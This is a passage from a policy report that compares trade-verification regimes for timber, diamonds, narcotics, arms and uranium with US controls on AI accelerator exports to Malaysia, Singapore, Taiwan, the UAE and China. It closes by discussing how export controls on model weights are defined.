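If a country fails to control its exports, pass adequate laws or file its annual reports, the convention's standing committee can recommend that all parties suspend trade with it, which means they stop accepting its documents. This is the convention's strongest response, and the committee used it against Guinea in 2013. In March 2023 the convention's secretariat told parties to suspend commercial trade in listed species with Mexico, because its plan to stop illegal fishing for the totoaba, a fish prized in China, was inadequate. Mexico produced a better plan, and the suspension ended within about three weeks. A suspension clearly puts pressure on a government that has legal exports to lose, but it puts less on one whose country's wildlife trade is already mostly illegal.

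The overall results are hard to judge because nobody knows what share of smuggled goods gets through. The *World Wildlife Crime Report* (2024) from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted seizures in 162 countries and territories between 2015 and 2021, involving about 4,000 species. These seizures show that officers do stop goods and that smuggling persists on a large scale. Officers sometimes find offences under one regime while checking for another. In 2018, Dutch officials reported a FLEGT timber shipment that included a CITES-listed species without a CITES permit.

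### Rough diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons with diamonds. The Kimberley Process, which began certifying rough (uncut) diamonds in 2003, was meant to keep such stones out of legal trade. It is a political arrangement, so each participant has to give it legal force through its own law. The European Union did this with *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002).

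A government office in the exporting country issues a certificate for each shipment of rough diamonds, which travels in a sealed, tamper-resistant container. Participants in the scheme may trade rough diamonds only with one another. A country that stays out, or that the others suspend, has no legal access to nearly all the world's buyers and cutting centres.

According to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*, an importer bringing diamonds into Britain declares them, and customs officers check them as necessary, sometimes by opening the container with an expert valuer present. Customs can seize the stones if the seals are broken or no valid certificate identifies the consignment. If customs find no problem, they release the diamonds and pass the certificate to the Government Diamond Office, which formally confirms the import to the exporting country.

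The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) asks every importing participant to confirm receipt promptly to the exporting authority, a step that BIS's standard rules for chips lack. Sierra Leone's certificate of 2000, which predates the scheme, already required the importing country to confirm the certificate number, weight and value, according to the World Diamond Council. If a confirmation fails to arrive, the exporting authority can ask where the diamonds went. If one arrives for a certificate that the authority never issued, it has found a forgery. The Kimberley Process has warned that traders have been shown fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

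Instead of forging a certificate, smugglers can more easily carry uncertified diamonds into a neighbouring country, mix them with local production and obtain a genuine certificate there. This weakened the Kimberley Process's suspension of the Central African Republic, imposed in May 2013 after rebels had seized power. By late 2014, a UN panel of experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats worth $24 million. The Process later allowed exports from approved zones and lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024. The suspension was much more effective at stopping legal exports, including those of miners who had nothing to do with the rebels, than at stopping smuggling.

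It is also hard to tell how much the scheme reduced the trade in conflict diamonds, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before certification began, and the trade would probably have shrunk anyway.

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so it doesn't cover stones that bring revenue to a government at war. Russia is a participant and still issues valid certificates despite its invasion of Ukraine. The G7 countries and the EU therefore imposed their own ban on direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024 and, from March, began to restrict Russian stones cut in other countries.

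To enforce the second ban, customs needed to know where each stone was mined, which a Kimberley certificate often does not show. The US Treasury regulation *Kimberley Process Certificate* requires the certificate to name a country of origin only if the whole parcel comes from one country. Traders routinely mix stones from different countries when sorting them by size and quality. The certificates also stop applying once a stone is cut and polished. The G7 planned to register rough stones and track them through cutting, with Antwerp as a main checkpoint. African producers objected to the cost and delay, and the EU has postponed compulsory tracing more than once.

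### Comparing what two countries recorded

Where both countries keep records, investigators can compare the records to look for discrepancies. If Ghana records 100 tonnes of sawn wood going to Germany and Germany records 130 tonnes arriving from Ghana, 30 tonnes may have left without passing Ghana's controls. If Germany records only 70 tonnes, some of the wood may have gone elsewhere.

Export and import records can also differ for many innocent reasons. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. Import values often include freight and insurance, while export values don't. The two customs services may classify the same product, such as a door, differently. In CITES data, some exporting countries report the permits they issued, including unused ones, which makes their exports look too large.

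The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei avoided much of this problem in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) by testing whether gaps in trade records grew with the tax rate. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. A one-percentage-point higher tax rate was associated with about 3% more evasion, as measured by the gap between the two records. Ordinary errors would not be expected to grow with the tax rate, so the pattern was good evidence of cheating, even though no single gap would have been.

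The Commission's timber figures for 2018 appear to show a large quantity of unlicensed timber, but only because of one unexplained entry. The figures compare two sets of records from importing countries, the weight on accepted licences and the weight cleared by customs. The licences came to 694 million kg and the customs records to 2,993 million kg, of which 2,470 million kg was bedroom furniture reported by British customs. That was about a hundred times the weight on the corresponding licences, and Britain never explained the figure. Without that entry, the customs total drops to 523 million kg, about 25% less than the licences. Italy and Romania had sent no customs data, which could account for part of the shortfall.

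Comparing exports with production can be more revealing. In 2004 the Kimberley Process expelled the Republic of the Congo (the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic) because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly have mined, even though its certificates were genuine. The equivalent check for chips is to compare purchases with the data centre's power supply, and this comparison made OBON's alleged purchases look suspicious. Comparing trade records would be harder because international customs codes group AI servers with other computers. The importing country would have to record them separately, as the US export filing does.

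### Why importing states accepted these documents

Access to a market gave exporting countries a reason to issue documents that others would trust. The threat of exclusion is strongest for diamonds, because a supplier outside the Kimberley Process has few legal buyers. The timber scheme relied more on a reward, the green lane, which has been too small or too distant to persuade most countries. Twenty years after the regulation, only Indonesia and Ghana issue licences. Fern's *Ghana's FLEGT licences are here* reports that the EU has unilaterally ended its agreement with Cameroon and appears disenchanted with the process, although Côte d'Ivoire signed an agreement in 2024.

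The exporting and importing states also have to identify the licensed goods in the same way. The timber regulation and the Kimberley Process use customs codes, and CITES lists species by scientific name. A customs officer who sees code 4412, the code for plywood, on a declaration from Indonesia knows that the shipment needs a licence. The American thresholds for accelerators depend on processing performance and, in some cases, on who will rent the chips, and neither appears on an ordinary customs declaration.

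The officer also needs the legal power to refuse the goods. In all three regimes the importing state created that power in its own law, so a Dutch official who stops Indonesian plywood is enforcing European law. A Malaysian officer could turn away a crate of chips because its export broke American rules only if Malaysian law made that a ground for refusal.

Trust in the issuer rests partly on practical arrangements. Importing authorities hold specimen stamps and signatures, know whom to ask about a doubtful licence, and can stop accepting a country's documents. The EU also allows independent monitors appointed under its timber agreements to see relevant import records. These arrangements establish that the right office issued the document, but that offers little assurance if the office is corrupt, as the case of the Guinean apes shows.

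The importing state's own wish to keep the goods out would be the hardest feature to reproduce for chips. European governments did not want illegal timber, and diamond-trading countries feared a consumer boycott. The importer of an accelerator generally wants it, and the exporter's government is the one that would like the shipment refused. Even an importing state willing to check licences would be checking only the first delivery. Once Dutch customs release a shipment of plywood, for example, the importer can sell it to anyone in the EU, and the FLEGT licence stays in the competent authority's files.

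## Permission from the importing state first: drugs, strategic goods and nuclear material

Dutch officials see a timber licence only after Indonesia has issued it, but for narcotic drugs the importing government must approve the purchase before the exporting government may authorise the shipment. The importing government later reports how much arrived. Western governments once used a similar procedure for strategic goods, and suppliers of arms and uranium still ask the buyer's side for promises before they deliver.

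### Narcotic drugs

The procedure for drugs goes back to the Geneva Convention of 1925, and the League of Nations reviewed it in *Studies and Documents Regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935). The current version is in Article 31 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, a UN treaty that covers morphine, fentanyl, cocaine and many other drugs.

Suppose a medical wholesaler in Nairobi orders 10 kg of morphine sulphate from a manufacturer in England. The wholesaler first obtains an import certificate from the Kenyan authorities and sends it to the manufacturer, which needs it to get an export authorisation from the British Home Office. The authorisation gives the drug, the quantity, both companies and the period allowed for the shipment, and must quote the number and date of the Kenyan certificate. One copy travels with the morphine, and the Home Office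 sends another directly to the Kenyan government. Border officials must detain a consignment that arrives without its copy. When the morphine reaches Nairobi, the Kenyan government writes the amount received on the export authorisation and returns it to the Home Office.

If Kenyan officials find only 9.2 kg, the Home Office will see that 800 g, enough for 80,000 doses of 10 mg, disappeared on the way. The manufacturer can't explain the gap by claiming it packed less, because British officials must correct the authorisation when a smaller quantity leaves the country. The Home Office won't know who took the morphine, but it will know which flight and warehouses to ask about. The records can also differ when no morphine is missing. Ten kilograms of morphine sulphate contain about 7.5 kg of pure morphine, so a quarter of the shipment will seem to have vanished if one government records the salt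 and the other the pure drug.

If nothing arrives, Kenya must still return the authorisation once the import period ends, so the Home Office has a date after which it should start asking questions.

Limits on how much each country may buy are one defence against forged import certificates. Governments estimate how much of each drug they will need for medicine and science in the coming year, and exporting countries may not knowingly exceed the total. A forged order for 500 kg of morphine would stand out if the named importing country had estimated 40 kg. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body set up by treaty, administers these estimates and approved more than 3,800 of them in 2024, according to its *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025). The estimates apply even to countries that have not joined the treaties. As a last resort,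 the Board can recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with a country that breaks the rules.

Governments can exchange the documents electronically through the Board's International Import and Export Authorization System (I2ES). The exporting authority receives the import authorisation from the importing government instead of from the company that wants the drugs, which makes forgery harder. I2ES also compares the order with the importing country's estimate and lets the importing authority confirm the quantity online. ehospice's *New import/export system for controlled medicines launched by International Narcotics Control Board* reports that palliative care experts hoped faster licensing would improve the supply of painkillers. Doubtful papers still turn up, and over five years INCB helped governments verify authorisations and transactions in 73 cases involving psychotropic substances,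 such as sedatives, which come under a separate treaty.

The procedure is lighter for precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. The exporting government announces the shipment in advance on another INCB platform, so that the importing government can object. More than 190 countries and territories used the platform in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments, according to Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*. In March 2025, authorities used it to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control three months earlier.

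The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the* (2026) reports the Board's assessment that very little of the legal drug supply leaks into illegal markets, and that diversion of psychotropic substances has "virtually stopped". There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to chips. The Board helps to run the system it is judging. More importantly, drug traffickers can make their own fentanyl and methamphetamine, so they have less need to steal from legal shipments. Nobody can make an H100 in a hidden laboratory, so a Chinese buyer who wants one has to get it from the legal supply.

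The receipt also depends on an honest official. If an official in Nairobi certifies that 10 kg arrived but lets a friend take 800 g, the two governments' figures will still agree. The treaty partly compensates for this by requiring Kenya to report its national stocks and consumption to the Board, license the companies that handle narcotics, and make those companies keep records, so the thief would also have to falsify the wholesaler's books.

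### Strategic goods in the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). They used two documents to prevent buyers in allied countries from passing the goods on.

Suppose an American firm was selling a machine tool to a company in France. The French company had to promise its own government that it would bring the tool to France and would not re-export or divert it without French permission. The French government then issued an import certificate, which the American exporter needed for its licence. For some sales, the US government also asked for a delivery verification form. French customs certified this form after the French company showed proof that the tool had entered the country. The company then sent the form to the exporter, which passed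 it to the American licensing office. This route was weaker than the one for drugs, because the form passed through the two companies whose honesty it was meant to confirm.

A government could also put a triangular stamp on the certificate if the buyer didn't plan to bring the goods into the country or wasn't sure whether it would. The exporting country then knew that the goods might go somewhere else.

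When BIS proposed to drop the system, one company argued that a government that issued a certificate took responsibility for any later export of the goods. BIS replied that a certificate only notified the importing government of a planned import, and that US law made the exporter responsible for what happened next. BIS was probably right about the certificate by then. But while COCOM existed, its members had agreed to restrict the same goods, so France had its own reasons to hold the importing company to its promise. COCOM disbanded in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves licensing decisions to each member, and its founding document doesn't mention import certificates.

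The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) argues against the system of import certificates and delivery verifications. The import certificate contained no statement about how the buyer would use the goods, and a delivery verification gave less assurance than a visit by American officials. Many other Wassenaar members didn't require certificates from their exporters, so American firms lost time to competitors while waiting for signed paper originals to arrive by post. BIS had tried to change the system through Wassenaar, but the members couldn't agree.

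The final rule, in the Federal Register (2015), ended both requirements for American exports on 13 March 2015. BIS had planned to ask most of the affected exporters for a signed statement from the buyer instead, but after companies objected, it required one only for major defence equipment. Many licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000 still required an end-user statement from the Chinese government, and the exporter could not ship until it had a copy.

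A small part of the old system survives for imports into the United States. An American importer can still fill in a delivery verification form for a foreign supplier, but PRIA's *Commerce Extends Import Delivery Proof for Key Goods* puts the total work at 14 hours for 21 respondents. Since 30 September 2025, BIS has also stopped requiring most applicants for firearms licences to upload a foreign import permit, according to *BIS Rescinds Biden Era Firearms Export Rule*.

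### Arms: promises and inspections

Arms exporters commonly ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer or its government names the final user and promises not to pass the weapons on without permission. For the most sensitive equipment, the United States uses the DSP-83, or Nontransfer and Use Certificate. The foreign buyer and end user sign it, and the State Department can require the foreign government to sign as well.

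A genuine certificate does little to prevent diversion if the government that issued it is helping with the diversion. In March 1999 a plane brought 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons to Burkina Faso, whose defence ministry had signed a certificate naming the country as their final destination. UN experts reported in 2000 that another aircraft had then carried the weapons to Liberia, which was arming the rebels in Sierra Leone. A delivery verification from Burkina Faso would have been accurate, since the weapons did arrive there.

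The United States therefore also checks buyers and deliveries itself. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, officials look into foreign buyers before approving a sale and may visit them after delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* summarises the results for the 2025 fiscal year. Officials closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, or about 95. They gave these main reasons:

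| Reason | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Unreliable foreign party or damaging information about it | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 figures add up to 118, so some cases must have had more than one problem. In about one case in 17, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, which is what a delivery verification is supposed to check.

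The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that officials choose suspicious cases to check instead of sampling at random, and that some failures are minor breaches of an end-use agreement. These figures therefore don't show that a quarter of American arms exports are diverted. The trend is also unclear. The unfavourable share fell from more than a third in 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*, but refusals to cooperate rose by more than two-thirds.

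Friendly governments that buy directly from the United States are also suspected of breaking their promises. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs its own inspections of the goods it licenses, including chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,786 checks after delivery in the 2025 fiscal year and 54 before a licensing decision. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for each check after delivery. The report doesn't give the proportion of checks that found a problem. When BIS dropped delivery verification, it gave up a superficial check that foreign customs services could make on large numbers of shipments. It now relies on more thorough checks that its own staff can make on only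 a few.

### Nuclear material

Uranium suppliers have a different problem. Processing plants mix uranium from several countries, and after the first mixing nobody can tell which atoms came from which country. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese power company that buys Australian uranium. The company has it converted in Canada and enriched in France, turns it into fuel in Japan and sends the used fuel to Britain for reprocessing.

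Australia instead attaches an obligation to a quantity of uranium. It sells only to countries that have already agreed by treaty to conditions, which include using the material peacefully and getting Australia's consent before sending it to another country. Two rules then govern how the obligation follows the uranium through the accounts.

The equivalence rule applies when material loses its separate identity. If a plant mixes 100 tonnes of Australian uranium with 300 tonnes of the same kind from Canada, it designates 100 tonnes of the mixture as Australian-obligated. Under the proportionality rule, whatever is produced from the mixture carries the obligation in the same proportion. If the plant enriches all 400 tonnes, a quarter of the enriched uranium and a quarter of the leftover depleted uranium are Australian-obligated. So is a quarter of the plutonium that forms when a reactor burns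 the fuel.

The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* explains that a plant can't replace enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium. Otherwise the plant could move the obligation to inferior material and keep the good uranium free of conditions, which would make the accounts worthless.

All this works because the total is conserved. A plant can't create uranium by copying it, so the amount that should be in stock follows from a simple sum:

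expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − known losses

A plant that starts with 200 tonnes, receives 1,000, ships 950 and measures 2 tonnes in its waste should have 248 tonnes left. If inspectors measure 246, the operator has to explain the missing 2 tonnes. A reactor complicates the calculation because it consumes uranium and makes plutonium, but physicists can estimate both changes. When material moves between countries, both governments record the transfer and agree on the point where responsibility passes, so one of them is always answerable for the material.

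Measurement error limits how much the sum can reveal. Critics raised this problem with an Australian parliamentary committee examining the country's uranium exports. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts can be off by 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

Owners can also exchange obligations on equal quantities of uranium in different places without moving it. In the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, Friends of the Earth Sydney objects that actual Australian atoms can end up in the French and British weapons programmes. This is true, but keeping every Australian atom in a reactor would not help much, because a country that receives Australian uranium for its power stations can use more of its own for weapons.

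BIS's limit on rented computing power also works by quantity, and an operator can't sell more computing time than its chips can supply. Chips can be checked more strictly than uranium because each has its own key, and they are easier to count than plutonium is to weigh. A file of model weights can't be accounted for by quantity, because copying it increases the total.

### A return receipt for the Johor servers

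If Malaysia and the United States adopted the drug procedure for accelerators, Malaysia would approve the Johor operator's import of 512 chips before BIS issued the licence. When the crates arrived, Malaysian customs would report the number received directly to BIS. If a reseller sent the crates to Shenzhen instead, BIS would get no report and would have a reason to investigate within weeks. At present, BIS may never learn whether the servers arrived.

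A customs receipt would have been less useful in the case of the Super Micro servers, because an honest officer could have confirmed that they arrived in Southeast Asia before they allegedly went on to China. Catching that kind of diversion would require a receipt from the data centre that lists each chip, as well as domestic controls on resale in Malaysia like those Kenya has for morphine.

An electronic exchange would largely avoid the delays BIS complains about with paper certificates, and the two governments could add the missing statement about end use. Giving Malaysia a reason to report honestly would be harder. Kenya doesn't want morphine on its streets, so it benefits from finding out that 800 g are missing. A government that wants more data centres, and thinks of the chip controls as an American concern, gains little by reporting that 50 accelerators have disappeared, and might even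 lose future deliveries. BIS can offer something in return, because it already considers Malaysia's cooperation when deciding whether to approve the next shipment. But it would have to treat a reported loss as a sign of cooperation, or Malaysian officials would learn to certify whatever number was on the licence.

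## How importing states have treated AI chips

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a Strategic Trade Permit to export, tranship or move in transit "high-performance AI chips of US origin", according to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The permit doesn't cover imports. The 64 servers bound for Johor could therefore enter without any Malaysian officer asking for the American licence, but the operator would need Malaysian permission to send them on to Thailand or China.

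### Malaysia's permit

The permit is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Under that section, a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse the goods. MITI applied the permit to all shipments of these chips, even though section 12 requires notice only when the company knows of or suspects misuse. A company selling used H100s to an apparently honest buyer in Bangkok might therefore dispute that it had to notify anyone. Adding the chips to the list would probably resolve this, and MITI said in 2025 that it was considering doing so.

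The United States influenced the timing of Malaysia's permit. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* described draft US restrictions shortly before Malaysia introduced the permit, and *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) attributes the permit to US pressure.

The first prominent test is Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought its chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law would justify an investigation. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that a day later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any. Both positions can be right, because Malaysia restricts sending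 the chips abroad, but the minister knew of no Malaysian law against letting a Chinese company use them in Johor, a use that the November US rule may forbid without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia.

### Counting chips and megawatts

Johari also announced a Malaysian law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many accelerators they import. The duty would cover only chips under US export controls, so US regulations would determine the law's scope. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

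Electricity figures are a crude check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that they cannot reveal how many chips a site holds, because consumption varies with the workload, cooling and other equipment. Fifty missing H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would reduce the load of a 50-megawatt data centre by 35 kilowatts, or 0.07%, which is too little to notice on the bill. A buyer like OBON, which allegedly lacked 100 megawatts, would be much easier to spot. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or accept inspections, and without either the government would struggle to confirm an operator's count.

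Malaysia has its own reasons to want the chips to stay. Johari said that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating, and The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) puts their combined maximum demand at about 23,500 megawatts. The government plans to charge operators for power they reserve but don't use. Chips that go to Shenzhen leave reserved power unused in Johor, so Malaysia, like BIS, has reason to discourage re-exports.

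Malaysia and the United States want different things when the chips stay in Johor and a Chinese company rents them. A busy data centre benefits the local economy about as much whether its customer is Alibaba or a Malaysian bank. As of late November, the ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Jakarta Post, called this understandable, since most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The ministry had also not yet issued an official notice about the US rule, because it was still asking Washington to clarify it.

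### Singapore and Taiwan prosecute the lie

Singapore's government has said it isn't legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it won't let companies use Singapore to evade them. Its prosecutors have relied on Singapore's own law against fraud. Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports the central allegation that three people conspired in 2024 to mislead Dell into believing that a local company, Aperia International, would be the end user of servers it bought. The servers then went to Malaysia, and the authorities could not say whether that was their final destination.

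By November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. The latest defendant faces 41 charges over 41 transactions involving 917 servers, and each charge carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecution has to prove that somebody deceived the seller or knowingly handled the proceeds, so the court doesn't have to decide whether anyone broke American law.

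The method works only if someone lied, so it would not cover a buyer who openly told Dell that it would rent the servers to a Chinese company. The case began with an anonymous tip rather than a border check, and a border check in Singapore would miss most of the trade. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, but the Singaporean government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in its data centres.

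Singapore's police and customs have also jointly investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers meant for Malaysia. ETV Bharat's *Singapore In The Eye Of The Nvidia Storm* (2026) summarises the Home Affairs Ministry's account. In February 2026 the authorities concluded that they did not have enough evidence to show that a woman associated with the company had committed offences linked to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for downplaying her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. The wider investigation continues.

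Taiwan's prosecutors took a similar approach in the case of the 130 servers, relying mainly on charges of breach of trust and forgery. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information, and some set up a company in Japan that helped move eight of the machines, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Unlike Singapore, Taiwan has kept some servers in the country, namely the 56 that its customs officers stopped.

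### The United Arab Emirates and its list

BIS has treated the United Arab Emirates (UAE) much more generously. On 10 July 2026 it moved the country out of two groups that face tighter controls and into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. Advanced chips remain a partial exception. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of the rule, keeps the licence requirement unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on an approved list:

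- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

A company can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Listed recipients must still obey the restrictions on end use, including the November limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

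The list makes a chain of custody harder to build in one respect, because unlike a licence it sets no maximum quantity for G42, and it has only the word "reserved" in place of an address. BIS relies instead on the recipient's reliability, the UAE's export controls and an American export control officer stationed in the country. That may work well for a few large companies that BIS knows, but if chips went missing, there would be no licence to compare with the stock.

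The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects both to become American companies by then, and if they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The exemption for recipients in Malaysia is likewise based on American ownership. In both countries, the surest way to receive chips without a licence is to have an American parent, regardless of how well local customs operates.

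### China turns away licensed chips

Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases of US-licensed chips for months before it let H200s in, partly because it wanted to build up domestic chipmakers and worried about back doors. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says that Chinese AI companies had meanwhile used rented chips abroad "to great effect". That probably made it easier for Beijing to hold back imports.

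For months, Chinese officials kept out accelerators that had export licences, while vendors in Shenzhen sold unlicensed ones. Smuggled chips could avoid Beijing's restrictions because smugglers don't declare them, and US law has no force against their resale inside China. In the timber trade, by contrast, a Dutch official admits Indonesian plywood because it has an export licence.

Beijing's reluctance to import H200s may have done more to keep them out of China than the licence conditions did. But Washington cannot rely on that reluctance, because Beijing can change its mind whenever its companies' need for the chips outweighs its chipmakers' need for protection.

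### Compared with timber, diamonds and morphine

Importing states accepted timber licences, diamond certificates and drug authorisations under conditions that exist only in fragments for chips.

| Condition | Closest practice for chips | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control list | Malaysia's permit covers US-origin AI chips | In July 2025 the chips were not on Malaysia's own list |
| Document an officer can verify | Malaysia's permit for departing chips | No check of the US licence on arrival |
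| Duty to refuse | Taiwan's customs stopped 56 servers | The officers were checking exports, not imports |
| Return receipt | Malaysia offers to confirm chips to US authorities on request | BIS has to ask |
| Benefit to the importer | The UAE's licence-free list | BIS also cites military and commercial ties |

The return receipt looks the easiest to complete. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes Johari as saying of the US authorities, "They can always check with the government for us to confirm." That relies on the US to check, whereas Kenya has to report how much morphine arrived whether or not Britain asks. Johari's offer would work as a receipt if the Malaysian law required serial numbers and the US and Malaysian governments agreed to exchange them after each delivery.

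A duty to refuse is much further off. The closest Malaysia has come is advice against serving particular companies. On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The same day, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the national investment agency would advise every data centre not to host, lease space to or serve them. The response was fast, but an operator that ignored the advice would not necessarily break Malaysian law.

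### What American pressure can achieve

Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions under the November rule. Foreign companies and individuals could also be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The commerce secretary has to consult only the secretary of state or the national security adviser to add a sixth country to the licence requirement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

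Import restrictions are the least convincing of these threats. They would punish a whole economy for what a few companies did, and would hurt American buyers of Malaysian goods, including semiconductors. Entity listings are easier to impose and have already changed behaviour in Malaysia. Slower licences would also hurt Malaysia, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion).

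It is less clear that the pressure rewards cooperation. BIS named Malaysia as one of the five countries with a high risk of diversion 16 months after Malaysia began requiring permits for chips leaving the country. BIS could reply that the permits had not shown where the chips were, but a Malaysian official might reasonably conclude that they had gained Malaysia very little. Mexico's government knew that it needed a better totoaba plan to end its suspension from the wildlife trade, whereas A&O Shearman's summary of the BIS rule gives no conditions for leaving the list.

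Such conditions would have to differ by country. Fedasiuk says the rule targets places known for passing chips on or for renting them out on a large scale. The White House has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, and an export permit would not have prevented that. Fedasiuk suspects that Brazil's inclusion is related to its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

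Governments that already want American investment have the strongest reason to cooperate. The United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion in the same nine months, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for data centres to stay strong but to favour American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). That demand protects the builders, whose clients are mostly American, but does little for Malaysian-owned operators, which need a licence that their American competitors in Malaysia do not.

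The November rule, however, raises an objection about sovereignty, because it applies to a service that a Malaysian company provides from Malaysia to a customer it may serve under Malaysian law. WilmerHale says the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to services provided by non-US persons. No treaty that Malaysia has joined contains these limits. In its 2025 statement, Malaysia supported "multilaterally agreed commitments" and told companies to meet applicable international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions. This treats American rules more as a business risk than as law that Malaysia has adopted.

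American policy has also been hard to follow. The Commerce Department approved H200s for Tencent in China, but renting Tencent the same chips in Johor can require separate American permission. A Malaysian minister would find this awkward to explain to a local operator.

The objection is much weaker against prosecuting fraud or controlling re-exports, which Singapore and Malaysia already do under their own laws. It is also weak against a request to confirm, by serial number, that particular chips are still in Johor. Malaysia could report this fact about its own territory without taking a position on who may rent the chips.

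## Deciding when a model has been exported

People in Johor can use an American model while its weights stay in Virginia, so Malaysia could not confirm the model's location by serial number. A government that wants to license model exports therefore has to decide which event counts as the export. It might be copying the weights abroad, letting a foreigner use the model, or selling the company that owns it.

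Since January 2025, the United States has tried twice and China once to define when a model has been exported. The three attempts differ most over the simplest case, in which a customer abroad types a question and receives a reply. The first American rule did not cover it, the Commerce Department's letters of June 2026 required a licence for it, and China's draft rules exempt it.

### The American control on weights

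The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created export category 4E091, the first American control on model weights. It covered models whose training took at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), including later training such as fine-tuning on specialised data. It would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months to do 10^26 operations, and the 512 chips in Johor more than 15 years, if they ran 16-bit calculations at 40% of their top speed. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the definition.

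The BIS control did not cover published weights, which anyone could already download. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, and closed versions of published models if the extra training took at most 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a rival's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. The control would also exclude a closed version of the published model with another 2 × 10^25 operations of training.

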